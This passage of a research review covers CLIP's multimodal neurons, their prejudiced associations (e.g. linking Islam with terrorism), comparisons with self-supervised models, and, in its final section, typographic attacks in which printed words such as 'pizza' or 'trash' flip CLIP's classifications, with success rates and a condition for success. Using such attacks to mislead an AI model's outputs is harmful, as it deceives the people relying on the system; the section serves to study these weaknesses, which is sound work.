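Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. The model represents them with combinations of neurons, as it does less common emotions. "Bored", for example, is roughly relaxed plus grumpy. Goh and colleagues tested each emotion combination by increasing the activation of its most important neuron while the model processed a blank image. The model's score for the matching emotion word went up, so these neurons affect the output. A classifier that used only about three neurons per ImageNet category included the right label among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is high for so few neurons, though poor for a modern classifier.

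### The Trump neuron and weaker activations

Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated this neuron to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political symbols. The neuron responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Images from searches for "black rights" and "gay rights" lowered its activation to three to six standard deviations below zero, though this check used only ten images per search.

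The 90% figure measures how specific the neuron's strongest responses are, but not how many pictures of Trump it misses. Most images produce activations near zero, so a few missed pictures would be hard to notice among them.

Strong activations can also misrepresent what a neuron usually responds to. The neuron that responds most to the drawn word "Ghana" looks like an East Africa neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols activate it most strongly, but at medium levels, which are much more common, it responds mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues relied heavily on strong activations when they first interpreted the neurons, which weakens the 76% figure.

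Hough, Liu and Ryan, three students mentored by one of the article's co-authors, studied a smaller CLIP model in *clip enrichment circuits* and also found neurons for Trump, Buddha and hats. They expected the last block of layers to combine separate responses to words and pictures, and found one clear case, a neuron that combines the word "you" with bloody wounds, which they couldn't explain. But in about 86% of neurons, over 90% of the activation came straight from the previous block. This suggests that most of the combining happens earlier in the network, though the estimate comes from synthesised images and they were unsure of the method.

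Ghiasi and colleagues also provide some independent support for abstract features in CLIP. According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), they found features that respond to death or to music across images with no visual similarity.

### Inverse grounding

Many researchers hope to "ground" language models, or improve their understanding of the world, by also training them on images or other kinds of data. Goh and colleagues think CLIP shows the reverse. A text encoder tends to learn abstract topics, because words that occur together often concern the same subject. For the two encoders' outputs to match, either the text encoder must lose these topics or the image encoder must develop visual versions of them. They call the second outcome "inverse grounding".

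To test whether CLIP's image encoder represents words as word embeddings do, researchers drew words as pictures, passed them through the encoder, and subtracted the average output for all words. The results behave somewhat like word embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" include "gaming", "Nintendo" and "PlayStation". Those of "France" include "Paris" and the French words "les" and "des", whereas a standard word embedding gives other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen" in some versions of this test, but only after removing neurons that respond to spelling.

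The similar captions that accompany a thing and its written name would be enough to explain much of this, whether or not the text encoder has abstract topics. Inverse grounding also does not explain why the similarity appears in single neurons.

CLIP's limited ability to read other languages helps show what training rewards. Its captions were meant to be in English, but one neuron responds to "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias". Goh and colleagues suggest that some foreign text slipped through the filter, or that a model that has already learned the alphabet needs little data to learn another language. They found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, but it recognises many of these scripts, and Chinese or Arabic writing activates the neuron for the corresponding region. The loss would encourage this if English captions rarely translate a Chinese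 sign but often mention China. The objective is the same for every script, so the difference must come from the data.

### Social associations

The same process can turn prejudices in captions into visual features. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". The link also appears across the whole layer, where a picture of the word "terrorist" has a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that does not contain "terror". Combinations of neurons show similar links. The combination for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and the one for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people.

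OpenAI reported an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and another neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The second neuron's responses resemble mistakes that earlier photo-tagging systems made, so they may not depend on captions. A link between a religion and terrorism probably does come from text, either in captions or in the images themselves, because nothing in the appearance of a mosque suggests violence.

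A model can have a neuron for a sensitive topic without producing prejudiced output. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for hate speech could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. They found in tests on emotion words that some neurons affect the model's scores, but they did not measure how often these social associations change its answers in ordinary use.

### Captions or contrast

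CLIP's developers also gave Goh and colleagues an earlier version trained to write captions, with no contrastive loss. Its features "seem pretty similar" to CLIP's, according to the article's only remark directly about the role of the objective. This version is probably the model with a 63-million-parameter text transformer that Radford and colleagues trained before they switched to caption matching.

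Information theory gives a reason to expect similar features. For an image $x$ and a caption $y$ with words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the caption-writing loss is

$$L_{\text{write}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x)$$

The lowest average loss is the uncertainty that remains about the caption once the model has seen the image:

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y)-I(x;y)$$

So the image can lower the loss by at most $I(x;y)$ bits, the same quantity as in the bound for caption matching. In the shop example, reading the brand name lowers the loss by 12 bits for a model that writes captions and by about 11 bits for CLIP, so both losses strongly reward reading.

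The article's evidence can be arranged by whether a model was trained on captions and whether it was trained by contrast:

| | Contrastive loss | No contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Captions** | CLIP: multimodal neurons | Caption-writing version: similar features |
| **No captions** | Not examined | Inception v1: a face neuron that ignores drawings and text |

The top row suggests that multimodal neurons do not require a contrastive loss. The comparison is useful because the two models came from the same project and probably had much else in common. But the evidence is a passing remark with no counts or examples, and models described as "pretty similar" could still differ greatly in how many neurons respond to words or how strongly they respond.

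The right-hand column is much weaker evidence that captions are necessary. Inception v1 differs from the caption-writing model in architecture, data and age as well as in its objective. It learned from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, while CLIP's web images include comics, logos and posters. Inception may therefore ignore drawings of faces because it seldom saw any in training. Goh and colleagues also chose the neuron as an illustration, and they allow that earlier models may have multimodal neurons that nobody has found. The most informative missing case is a contrastive model trained on CLIP's images without their captions. If it had no multimodal neurons, captions would be the likely cause of CLIP's, but if it had them, the images would explain more.

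A model can learn to recognise a thing without being told its name. Ke (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, examined a model trained on images recorded from one child's point of view, paired with transcripts of what the parents said. Some of its neurons recognised objects whose names were not in the model's vocabulary. Language may matter more for connecting a neuron to a word than for forming the neuron.

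The objective does not determine which concepts get their own neurons. Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to include it in a neuron for Europe. Some have several neurons for parts of Africa, and others have just one. Which people get neurons appears to depend partly on the training data, which OpenAI collected in 2019. Goh and colleagues think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

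### Multimodal neurons in a language model

Inverse grounding assumes that at least one of the encoders can change. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system that connects a fixed image encoder, the self-supervised BEIT, to a fixed language model, GPT-J, which was trained only on text. The system's developers trained only a single linear layer between them, using pairs of images and captions. The system writes captions about as well as one with CLIP as its image encoder.

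The translation from image to words happens inside GPT-J, after the linear layer. Schwettmann and colleagues compared the linear layer's output with the nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary, and these words described the image no better than random ones did. They then looked for neurons in GPT-J with a large effect on the main noun in the caption, which they measured by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the noun's score. They also worked out which words each neuron makes more likely. One neuron that responds to horses in photographs makes "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

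About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted recognisable English words. To test whether the caption depends on high-scoring neurons, Schwettmann and colleagues switched off up to 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total. The probability of the noun fell by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

An image encoder can therefore supply the information needed for a caption without having learned from captions itself, and no part of this system needed a contrastive loss to connect images with words. Both points support the view that language matters more than contrast. But these neurons are in the language model, and they are "multimodal" in a different sense, in that they respond to a photograph of a horse and promote the word "horse" in the output. The results from photographs do not show whether a picture of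 the written word would also activate them. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) describes similar neurons in LLaVA, a vision-language assistant, which respond mainly to the part of the image that shows the named object. Neither study gives a reason to expect multimodal neurons inside a self-supervised image encoder.

### Does each neuron have one meaning?

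A neuron in CLIP affects the answer only through what it adds to the embedding, which may differ from what activates it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this in a version of CLIP built on a transformer. Switching a neuron off says little, because other neurons make up for the loss. They instead calculated how much each neuron contributes to the embedding through the attention heads in later layers. For any one neuron, this contribution was significant in fewer than 2% of images. It also pointed in nearly the same direction each time, so for neuron $n$ and image $I$ they could write it as

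$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction, $x_n(I)$ is its strength for that image, and $b_n$ is an average. The direction lies in the space that images share with text, so they could describe it as a weighted sum of text embeddings.

These descriptions often mixed concepts that seem unrelated, such as ships and cars. Part of the mixture may come from the method, which used as many as 128 pieces of text for one neuron. Some mixtures also resemble the associations that Goh and colleagues described. For example, one neuron's words include "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all fit winter. Gandelsman and colleagues confirmed that the listed concepts predict which images activate a neuron, so the mixtures are not only a product of the method.

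*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied the same kind of network as Goh and colleagues. In this network, several attention heads take the last layer's neurons as input, and each can use the same neuron differently. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced every neuron's contribution with a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they allowed one direction for each pair of neuron and head, accuracy did not fall. A neuron for butterflies, for example, contributes through one head mainly when the image shows clothing with butterflies on it. Some pairs still responded to a mix of unrelated images. A label like "butterfly neuron" is therefore a useful approximation, since a single direction preserves most of the accuracy, but it leaves out part of what the neuron does.

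In October 2026 Cammarata proposed that most such mixtures arise as a neuron's role expands during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The idea goes back to a short passage in the 2021 article about neurons with "conjoined" meanings, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Cammarata has also changed position on the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars. The 2021 article treated cats and cars as unrelated meanings, because synthesised images showed both a complete cat's head and the metal of a car. Cammarata now attributes both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford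 University dismisses Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

Cammarata blames architectural faults for Inception v1's hard-to-interpret neurons. If that is right, Inception v1 was a poor model to compare with CLIP, because much of the apparent difference between them could come from architecture. Those faults would not explain why the face neuron ignored text, since that neuron was already easy to interpret. A direct test would be to show drawn words to Cammarata's improved version of Inception v1, then train the same network on captions and show it the words again.

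## Comparing the concepts found in models trained differently

A concept found in CLIP is evidence about the effect of caption matching only if models trained in other ways lack it. Since 2017, researchers have compared trained models by counting the concepts that single neurons detect, looking for the same feature in several models, and measuring how similarly two models arrange the same images.

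### Counting detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored networks by the number of concepts that their neurons detect. They combined several collections of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures, and tested each neuron against 1,197 concepts. For neuron $k$ they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$, in every picture $x$. They then compared it with the outline $L_c(x)$ of concept $c$:

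$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A neuron counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04 for some concept. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area, but the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds. For the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

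Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet networks trained on labels with others trained on one of ten self-supervised tasks of the time, such as colouring a grey photograph or solving a jigsaw made from a photograph. Training on scene labels, such as "kitchen", produced the most detectors. The self-supervised networks had many detectors for textures but few for objects. The colouring network was given only grey images, so almost none of its neurons detected colours. A network trained to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame had some object detectors, which may help it identify the source of the sound.

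The number of detectors also depended on factors other than the task. Scene labels produced more detectors than ImageNet's object labels, and deeper architectures produced more than AlexNet. Adding batch normalisation, a common aid to training, lowered the count considerably while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy.

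Another of their experiments limits what any such count can prove. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations of a layer, $f(x)$, by a random rotation $Q$, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then

$$g\big(Q^{\top}Qf(x)\big)=g\big(f(x)\big)$$

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. The rotated layer has lost most of its detectors but none of its information.

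Newer self-supervised models do not seem to have the same shortage of object detectors. Stevens and colleagues found autoencoder features in DINOv2 for paintings, toilets, beds and cars. Suppressing these features had the same kind of selective effect as suppressing the "sand" feature. This shows that a model can learn usable object concepts without labels or captions, though it does not repeat the 2017 test, because autoencoder features are not neurons.

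### A Brazil feature and a crash feature

Stevens and colleagues also compared the concepts in CLIP and DINOv2 directly. Each of their autoencoders learned a dictionary of 24,576 features from 100 million patch activations. These activations came from the eleventh of the model's twelve layers and were computed from ImageNet photographs. To search a dictionary, a researcher highlights patches in a picture, adds up each feature's values across those patches, and looks at the ImageNet images that most activate the highest-scoring features.

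One CLIP feature responds to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the Belgian flag, which has the same colours as Germany's. A third responds to American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV. When Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's dictionary for a Brazil feature, the best candidate responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

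CLIP also has a feature for crashes, which responds to photographs of wrecked cars and planes and to cartoons of collisions. The nearest DINOv2 feature responds to only some of these pictures, and its top ImageNet images do not show crashes. DINOv2 seems to divide the examples among several features for visual details, such as crumpled metal.

Stevens and colleagues suggest that training on captions leads a model to group scenes that look different but mean the same thing, which fits the theory of caption matching. The autoencoder probably did not create the country features, because Goh and colleagues found region neurons in another CLIP model without using one.

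*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on CLIP that places swimming pools and billiards tables under one feature for "pool". Both are flat, coloured rectangles, but the shared English word more likely explains the grouping. This one example does not show how often CLIP's features group unrelated things because they share a word.

The evidence that DINOv2 lacks these concepts is much weaker than the evidence that CLIP has them. Stevens and colleagues picked a few features by hand out of tens of thousands. In each comparison they describe, they start from a CLIP feature and look for its counterpart in DINOv2. Two dictionaries rarely match entry for entry, so if they had started from DINOv2, they might have found just as many features that CLIP lacks.

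The choice of ImageNet also affects the comparison, because it has categories for lamps but none for countries. A DINOv2 feature that responded equally to lamps and Brazilian scenes would look like a lamp feature when judged by its top ImageNet images. But ImageNet cannot explain all the differences. CLIP's autoencoder learned its Brazil feature from the same photographs, so they must contain enough Brazilian imagery to learn one. CLIP's crash feature may also be less abstract than its name suggests, because it responds to damaged metal in general. The cartoons are the best evidence that it represents more than a texture.

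### What the counts of five, eight and nine measure

A 2026 result seems to suggest that CLIP has fewer concepts than self-supervised models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 5 active visual features per image for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. I-JEPA is a self-supervised encoder that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. The researchers take the figures to mean that the self-supervised encoders activate more concepts per image.

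The figures of 5, 8 and 9 are average counts of image patches, not of features inside the encoders. Kravets and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, Gemma-2-2B, through a single trained linear layer. They then examined the language model with autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text, whose features already had labels. At each of the language model's layers, they noted which patches activated these features most strongly. The figures are the average numbers of different patches that appear across all the layers. One patch can activate several concepts, and several patches can activate the same one, so the number of patches is a poor measure of the number of concepts.

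Counts of features inside an encoder are far higher. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes transcoders trained on all 12 layers of a CLIP model. Transcoders are related to autoencoders and imitate what a layer computes. These have 589,824 features in total, and an average image activates about 5% of them, or roughly 29,000. That is no better a count of CLIP's concepts, because it depends on how many features the researchers let each patch activate.

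A low count of patches suggests that the same few patches dominate across layers. In a related but more informative measurement, Kravets and colleagues took features whose labels named an object in a photograph and checked whether the most active patch lay inside a human-drawn box around that object. They also tried to edit the language model's description of a picture by changing only the object's patches, for example by subtracting the direction for "cat" or adding the one for "dog". Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 2, giving a 2 if the object changed and the description contained no invented details.

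| Encoder | Different patches across layers | Most active patch on the object | Removing an object (0–2) | Replacing an object (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | about 5 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | about 8 | 70% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | about 9 | 93% | 1.43 | 1.46 |

For an object that fills a fifth of the picture, a randomly chosen patch would do as well as CLIP's. CLIP's accuracy rose with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's.

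Work on CLIP alone offers a possible explanation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) studied outlier patches, which have unusually large activity and which earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. They moved a photograph's crop by one patch and compared where the model's attention fell in the area both crops shared. In one CLIP model, attention to ordinary patches shifted by about 2.5 patch-widths on average, and attention to outliers by 5.4. If CLIP stores facts about the whole scene in patches at nearly arbitrary positions, it may well associate the word "cat" with a background patch. However, outliers occur in large vision transformers generally, so they may not explain the gap between CLIP and DINOv2.

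The editing scores depend heavily on how the linear layer is trained. Kravets and colleagues had trained it with an extra loss that pushes image patches towards activity the text autoencoders can reconstruct. Without that loss, DINOv2 scored lower than CLIP on both removal (0.22 against 0.46) and replacement (0.06 against 0.38). Poor localisation also does not make a CLIP-based system much worse at answering questions about images. Trained without the extra loss, the CLIP and DINOv2 systems scored 43.0% and 43.5% on a standard set of these questions.

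### Features that models share

A search for differences between models will usually find some, so it helps to know how much they have in common. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that behave alike across models with different objectives, including a classifier, two versions of DINO, a masked autoencoder, CLIP and three image generators. They produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran them through the other models, and recorded each neuron's activity at every position in every image. They paired a generator neuron with an encoder neuron if each was among the other's five most strongly correlated neurons.

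A concept entered the shared dictionary only if the generator's neuron had such a partner in every encoder. About 50 concepts typically qualified for a given set of images. For pictures of people holding a tench, these included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, and features that are harder to name, such as contours and shading. Dravid and colleagues conclude that some visual concepts are inherent in the natural world, so models find them whatever their task.

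Their method could not have found every concept CLIP shares with the other models, and it does not measure which concepts only CLIP has. Every match goes through the generator, so a concept that the generator lacks cannot enter the dictionary even if all the encoders have it. Fifty concepts is also a small number for networks with thousands of neurons each. However, the overlap extends to newer and larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows matching neurons in image generators and in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, including a version with 4.4 billion parameters.

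Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built the comparison into the training of the autoencoder. They trained a single dictionary on the final layers of three models: DINOv2, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP, a caption-matching model with a modified loss. Each model has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ into the shared features and its own decoder $D^{(j)}$ out of them. At each step, training picks one model $i$ at random, turns its activity $A^{(i)}$ into feature values, and tries to rebuild the activity of all three models from those values:

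$$L_{\text{universal}}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

The shared features ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and the faces in crowds. Features shared by more models tended to be more important. The joint dictionary also contained shared features that autoencoders trained on one model at a time had missed. A model can therefore have a feature that its own autoencoder fails to find, which matters for the Brazil comparison.

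Thasarathan and colleagues also found features specific to DINOv2, although the loss favors shared ones. With three models there are nine combinations of source and target, and a fully shared feature can lower the loss in all nine, while a feature that only DINOv2 has can lower it in just one. Finding such features anyway is good evidence that DINOv2 represents things the other two models do not, so a search that starts only from CLIP is one-sided.

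### How models arrange whole sets of images

Two models might share few individual features and still treat the same images as similar. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models increasingly agree in this way as they improve. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on one statistical picture of the world whatever their architecture, data or objective. If so, the choice between captions and self-supervision would matter less for more capable models.

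A common measure of such similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $Z_f$ and $Z_g$ hold the embeddings that two models give to the same images, one row per image, with the average row subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z_f,Z_g)=\frac{\lVert Z_g^{\top}Z_f\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_f^{\top}Z_f\rVert_F\,\lVert Z_g^{\top}Z_g\rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 if the two models arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. It does not depend on which neurons encode which information, so the rotation that destroyed Bau and colleagues' detectors would not change it.

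Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. They estimated how much similarity arises by chance when the pairing between two models' embeddings is random, and corrected the scores for it. Most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists CKA among the measures affected. Agreement about neighbours remained. One way to measure this is to find the $k$ nearest images to each image in both models and calculate the average overlap:

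$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_f(i)\cap N_g(i)|}{k}$$

Gröger and colleagues found that models match in which images are neighbours but not in the distances between them. For example, two models may both place a Kestrel mug near other mugs, but differ in how near, and in where they place mugs relative to lamps or flags.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 models on 23 image datasets: 14 trained on captions, 20 self-supervised and 30 trained as classifiers. When mapped by similarity, the models grouped by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. The caption-trained models were the most similar to one another.

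They also asked whether two models that are alike on one dataset are alike on another. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the CKA scores of all the model pairs, and the average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between caption-trained models and classifiers. They suggest that labels and captions fit a model to particular categories, so its similarity to other models depends on whether those categories appear in the images. Another explanation they offer is that the layer researchers usually examine in a self-supervised model may be further from its training task.

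On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar embeddings. But accurate models did have similar embeddings on narrower datasets, such as flowers or pets, perhaps because fewer features distinguish one flower from another. The convergence that Huh and colleagues describe may therefore depend on the images used to test it.

The models could be grouping by training data rather than by objective. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap heavily in their sample. None of the caption-trained models was trained on ImageNet, and only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, which have billions of images. They found that dataset size mattered little for consistency, but that training on less diverse images had a noticeable effect. Their study also predates the correction by Gröger and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the similarity among caption-trained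 models would remain after applying it.

Differences in distance can have practical effects even where neighbours agree. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The two pictures might differ in the direction an animal faces or in the number of objects, details that captions often leave out. They turned these pairs into questions that vision-language assistants built on CLIP did poorly on. A later project, Cambrian-1, got better results by giving an assistant both encoders, and Stevens and colleagues suggest that this works because the two models' features complement each other.

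These pairs confirm the prediction that models trained to match captions miss what captions omit, but they don't show how large the problem is. Tong and colleagues selected only pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates, and a search for the reverse might also find some. Similarity scales also differ between models, so a score of 0.95 may be less exceptional in one than in another. The assistants' answers are better evidence than the similarity thresholds because they show that the lost distinctions affect a system's output.

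### Checking the autoencoders

Several of these comparisons rely on sparse autoencoders, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) raises doubts about how well they reveal a vision model's concepts. The paper describes ways an autoencoder can misrepresent a model. In feature splitting, the autoencoder divides one concept among several features. For example, "striped belly" might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to certain cases because more specific features respond to them instead.

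Either could produce the result that Stevens and colleagues found for crashes. If DINOv2's autoencoder had split a crash concept into crumpled metal, smoke and overturned vehicles, the model would appear to have no such concept because of the autoencoder, not self-supervision. Stevens and colleagues' interventions do not settle this, because they concern birds' plumage and the objects in scenes, not countries or crashes.

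Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2 on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly in one picture and a striped belly in the other. After matching features to human-labelled attributes, they checked whether the features for "striped belly" switched on when the stripes appeared and those for "plain belly" switched off. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the change, and moderate sizes worked best overall. Stevens and colleagues' dictionaries have 32 features for each number in the model's activity, and larger ones would not necessarily make the comparison more trustworthy.

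Existing quality measures could not reliably tell a trained autoencoder from an untrained one, according to Klotz and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when people look at the images. In a CLIP model, some features of trained autoencoders were clearer than those of random ones, but many features from two of the four layers examined were ambiguous. In a language model, a normal autoencoder scored 0.72 on a test of how well a single feature picks out a concept, while one whose decoder was frozen during training scored 0.67. A feature that seems to match a concept is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially when a researcher has thousands of features to choose from.

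Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried to automate the naming of features. Their system captions each part of an image, and a language model then generates a hypothesis about what a feature responds to from five images that activate it strongly. A language model uses this hypothesis to predict the feature's activity on new images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They checked the method in a study with human participants. The score did not correlate with the usual measures of quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, and those measures did not correlate with one another. Two dictionaries that do equally well on one measure may therefore differ greatly in how well people can understand them. Stevens and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at the resulting features,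 so it is unclear whether the CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries are equally good.

Paulo and Belrose, whom Chiaburu and colleagues cite as critics of autoencoders, found that autoencoders for language models learn different features when trained on the same data from different random starts. If the same is true of vision models, some of the differences between CLIP's dictionary and DINOv2's would also appear between two dictionaries trained on CLIP. A fair comparison would require training several autoencoders on each model and counting only differences larger than those between repeated runs.

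Even a feature that appears in every run can have a misleading name. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or just to fur. They separated CLIP's features by how much their activity changed when the crop shifted by one patch, and found that some are tied to a particular spot while others depend on the wider scene. Two models could each have a "dog" feature by the usual test but use it for different things.

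### Which differences hold up

The difference in localisation has the clearest link to the training objective. CLIP's loss depends only on one embedding for the whole image, so it does not directly train each patch's representation to match its own part of the image. DINOv2's loss includes predictions for individual hidden patches, and I-JEPA also learns by predicting parts of an image. Both localised information better than CLIP with three different language models. However, a system that reads all the patches may lose little from CLIP's weaker localisation.

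CLIP's tendency to group pictures by meaning or cultural association also holds up, because researchers have found it in different versions of CLIP and with different methods. Stevens and colleagues claim a broader contrast with DINOv2 than their evidence supports. They found single CLIP features for certain countries and for crashes, and no equally clear features in one DINOv2 dictionary, but they did not show that DINOv2 lacks the information. A linear probe trained to separate Brazilian from Argentinian street scenes would test this directly. If it succeeded on DINOv2's embeddings, the models would differ in how they represent the information, not in whether they have it.

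There is little evidence that one training objective gives a model more concepts than another. The number of concepts found changes with the width of the layer, the size of the dictionary and the set of test images. Caption matching and self-supervision also produce some of the same concepts, at least for colours, textures, parts and common objects.

None of these comparisons can fully separate the effect of captions from the effect of the images they came with. A self-supervised model trained on images like CLIP's might develop some of the same features. The comparisons also leave out the concepts most relevant to typographic attacks. Stevens and colleagues searched for features representing countries and crashes, but not for features that respond to both a spider and the written word "spider", and few ImageNet photographs would help an autoencoder learn such a feature.

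## Attacks that use written words

A neuron that responds both to spiders and to the word "spider" is a security problem only if the written word can change the model's answer. Goh and colleagues tested whether it could after Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read. They put false handwritten labels on common objects, such as an apple, and the labels often changed CLIP's answer.

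### The first trials

Labelling objects by hand is slow, so Goh and colleagues automated the attack. They printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same positions and font each time. A linear probe trained on CLIP's image encoder sorted the photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Without the added words, it classified 74.2% of them correctly. An attack succeeded if the probe's top prediction changed to the category the attacker wanted.

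| Printed word | Category the attacker wanted | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a success rate of 97% while changing about 7% of the pixels. In one example, CLIP's top label for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" printed across the photograph, "pizza" got 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. Goh and colleagues compare these results with adversarial patches, which are stickers with a computer-optimised pattern designed to fool a model. The success rates were similar, though they were measured on different models. A written word requires no optimisation or access to the model.

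These figures describe words that the researchers selected for their effect. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that respond to text, and "shark" and "pizza" by trying out short category names. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) repeated the eight-position attack on OpenCLIP with all 579 one-word ImageNet category names, using 30,940 photographs that the model had classified correctly. Success varied widely between words, and they counted a word as "highly effective" if it produced its own category in more than 20% of photographs, so a success rate of 95% is far from typical.

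Let $z$ be the embedding of the original photograph and $\delta$ the change that the printed word makes to it. A probe gives each category $k$ the score $w_k\cdot z$, where $w_k$ holds the weights for that category. The attack category $a$ overtakes the true category $o$ when

$$(w_a-w_o)\cdot\delta\;>\;(w_o-w_a)\cdot z$$

The left side is how far the word pushes the embedding towards the word's category, and the right side is the true category's lead before the attack. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that words worked best on photographs that the model had classified with little confidence, and on those whose embeddings were already close to the word's. An attacker can use this to choose a different word for each picture, which is harder to notice than the same word on all of them. Blocking every picture that contains text would be impractical, because about half of the images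 in LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web images, contain text.

The probe does not use CLIP's text encoder, and it learned its weights from labelled photographs. Yet the printed word "trash" moved embeddings towards those of waste containers, so the image encoder's output must itself link the word to the thing. A new classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings, without the text encoder, would probably have the same weakness. Part of the effect could come from the probe, if some waste containers in ImageNet have "trash" written on them and the probe learned to use the word. That explanation is less convincing for "meow", which seldom appears in photographs of Siamese cats.

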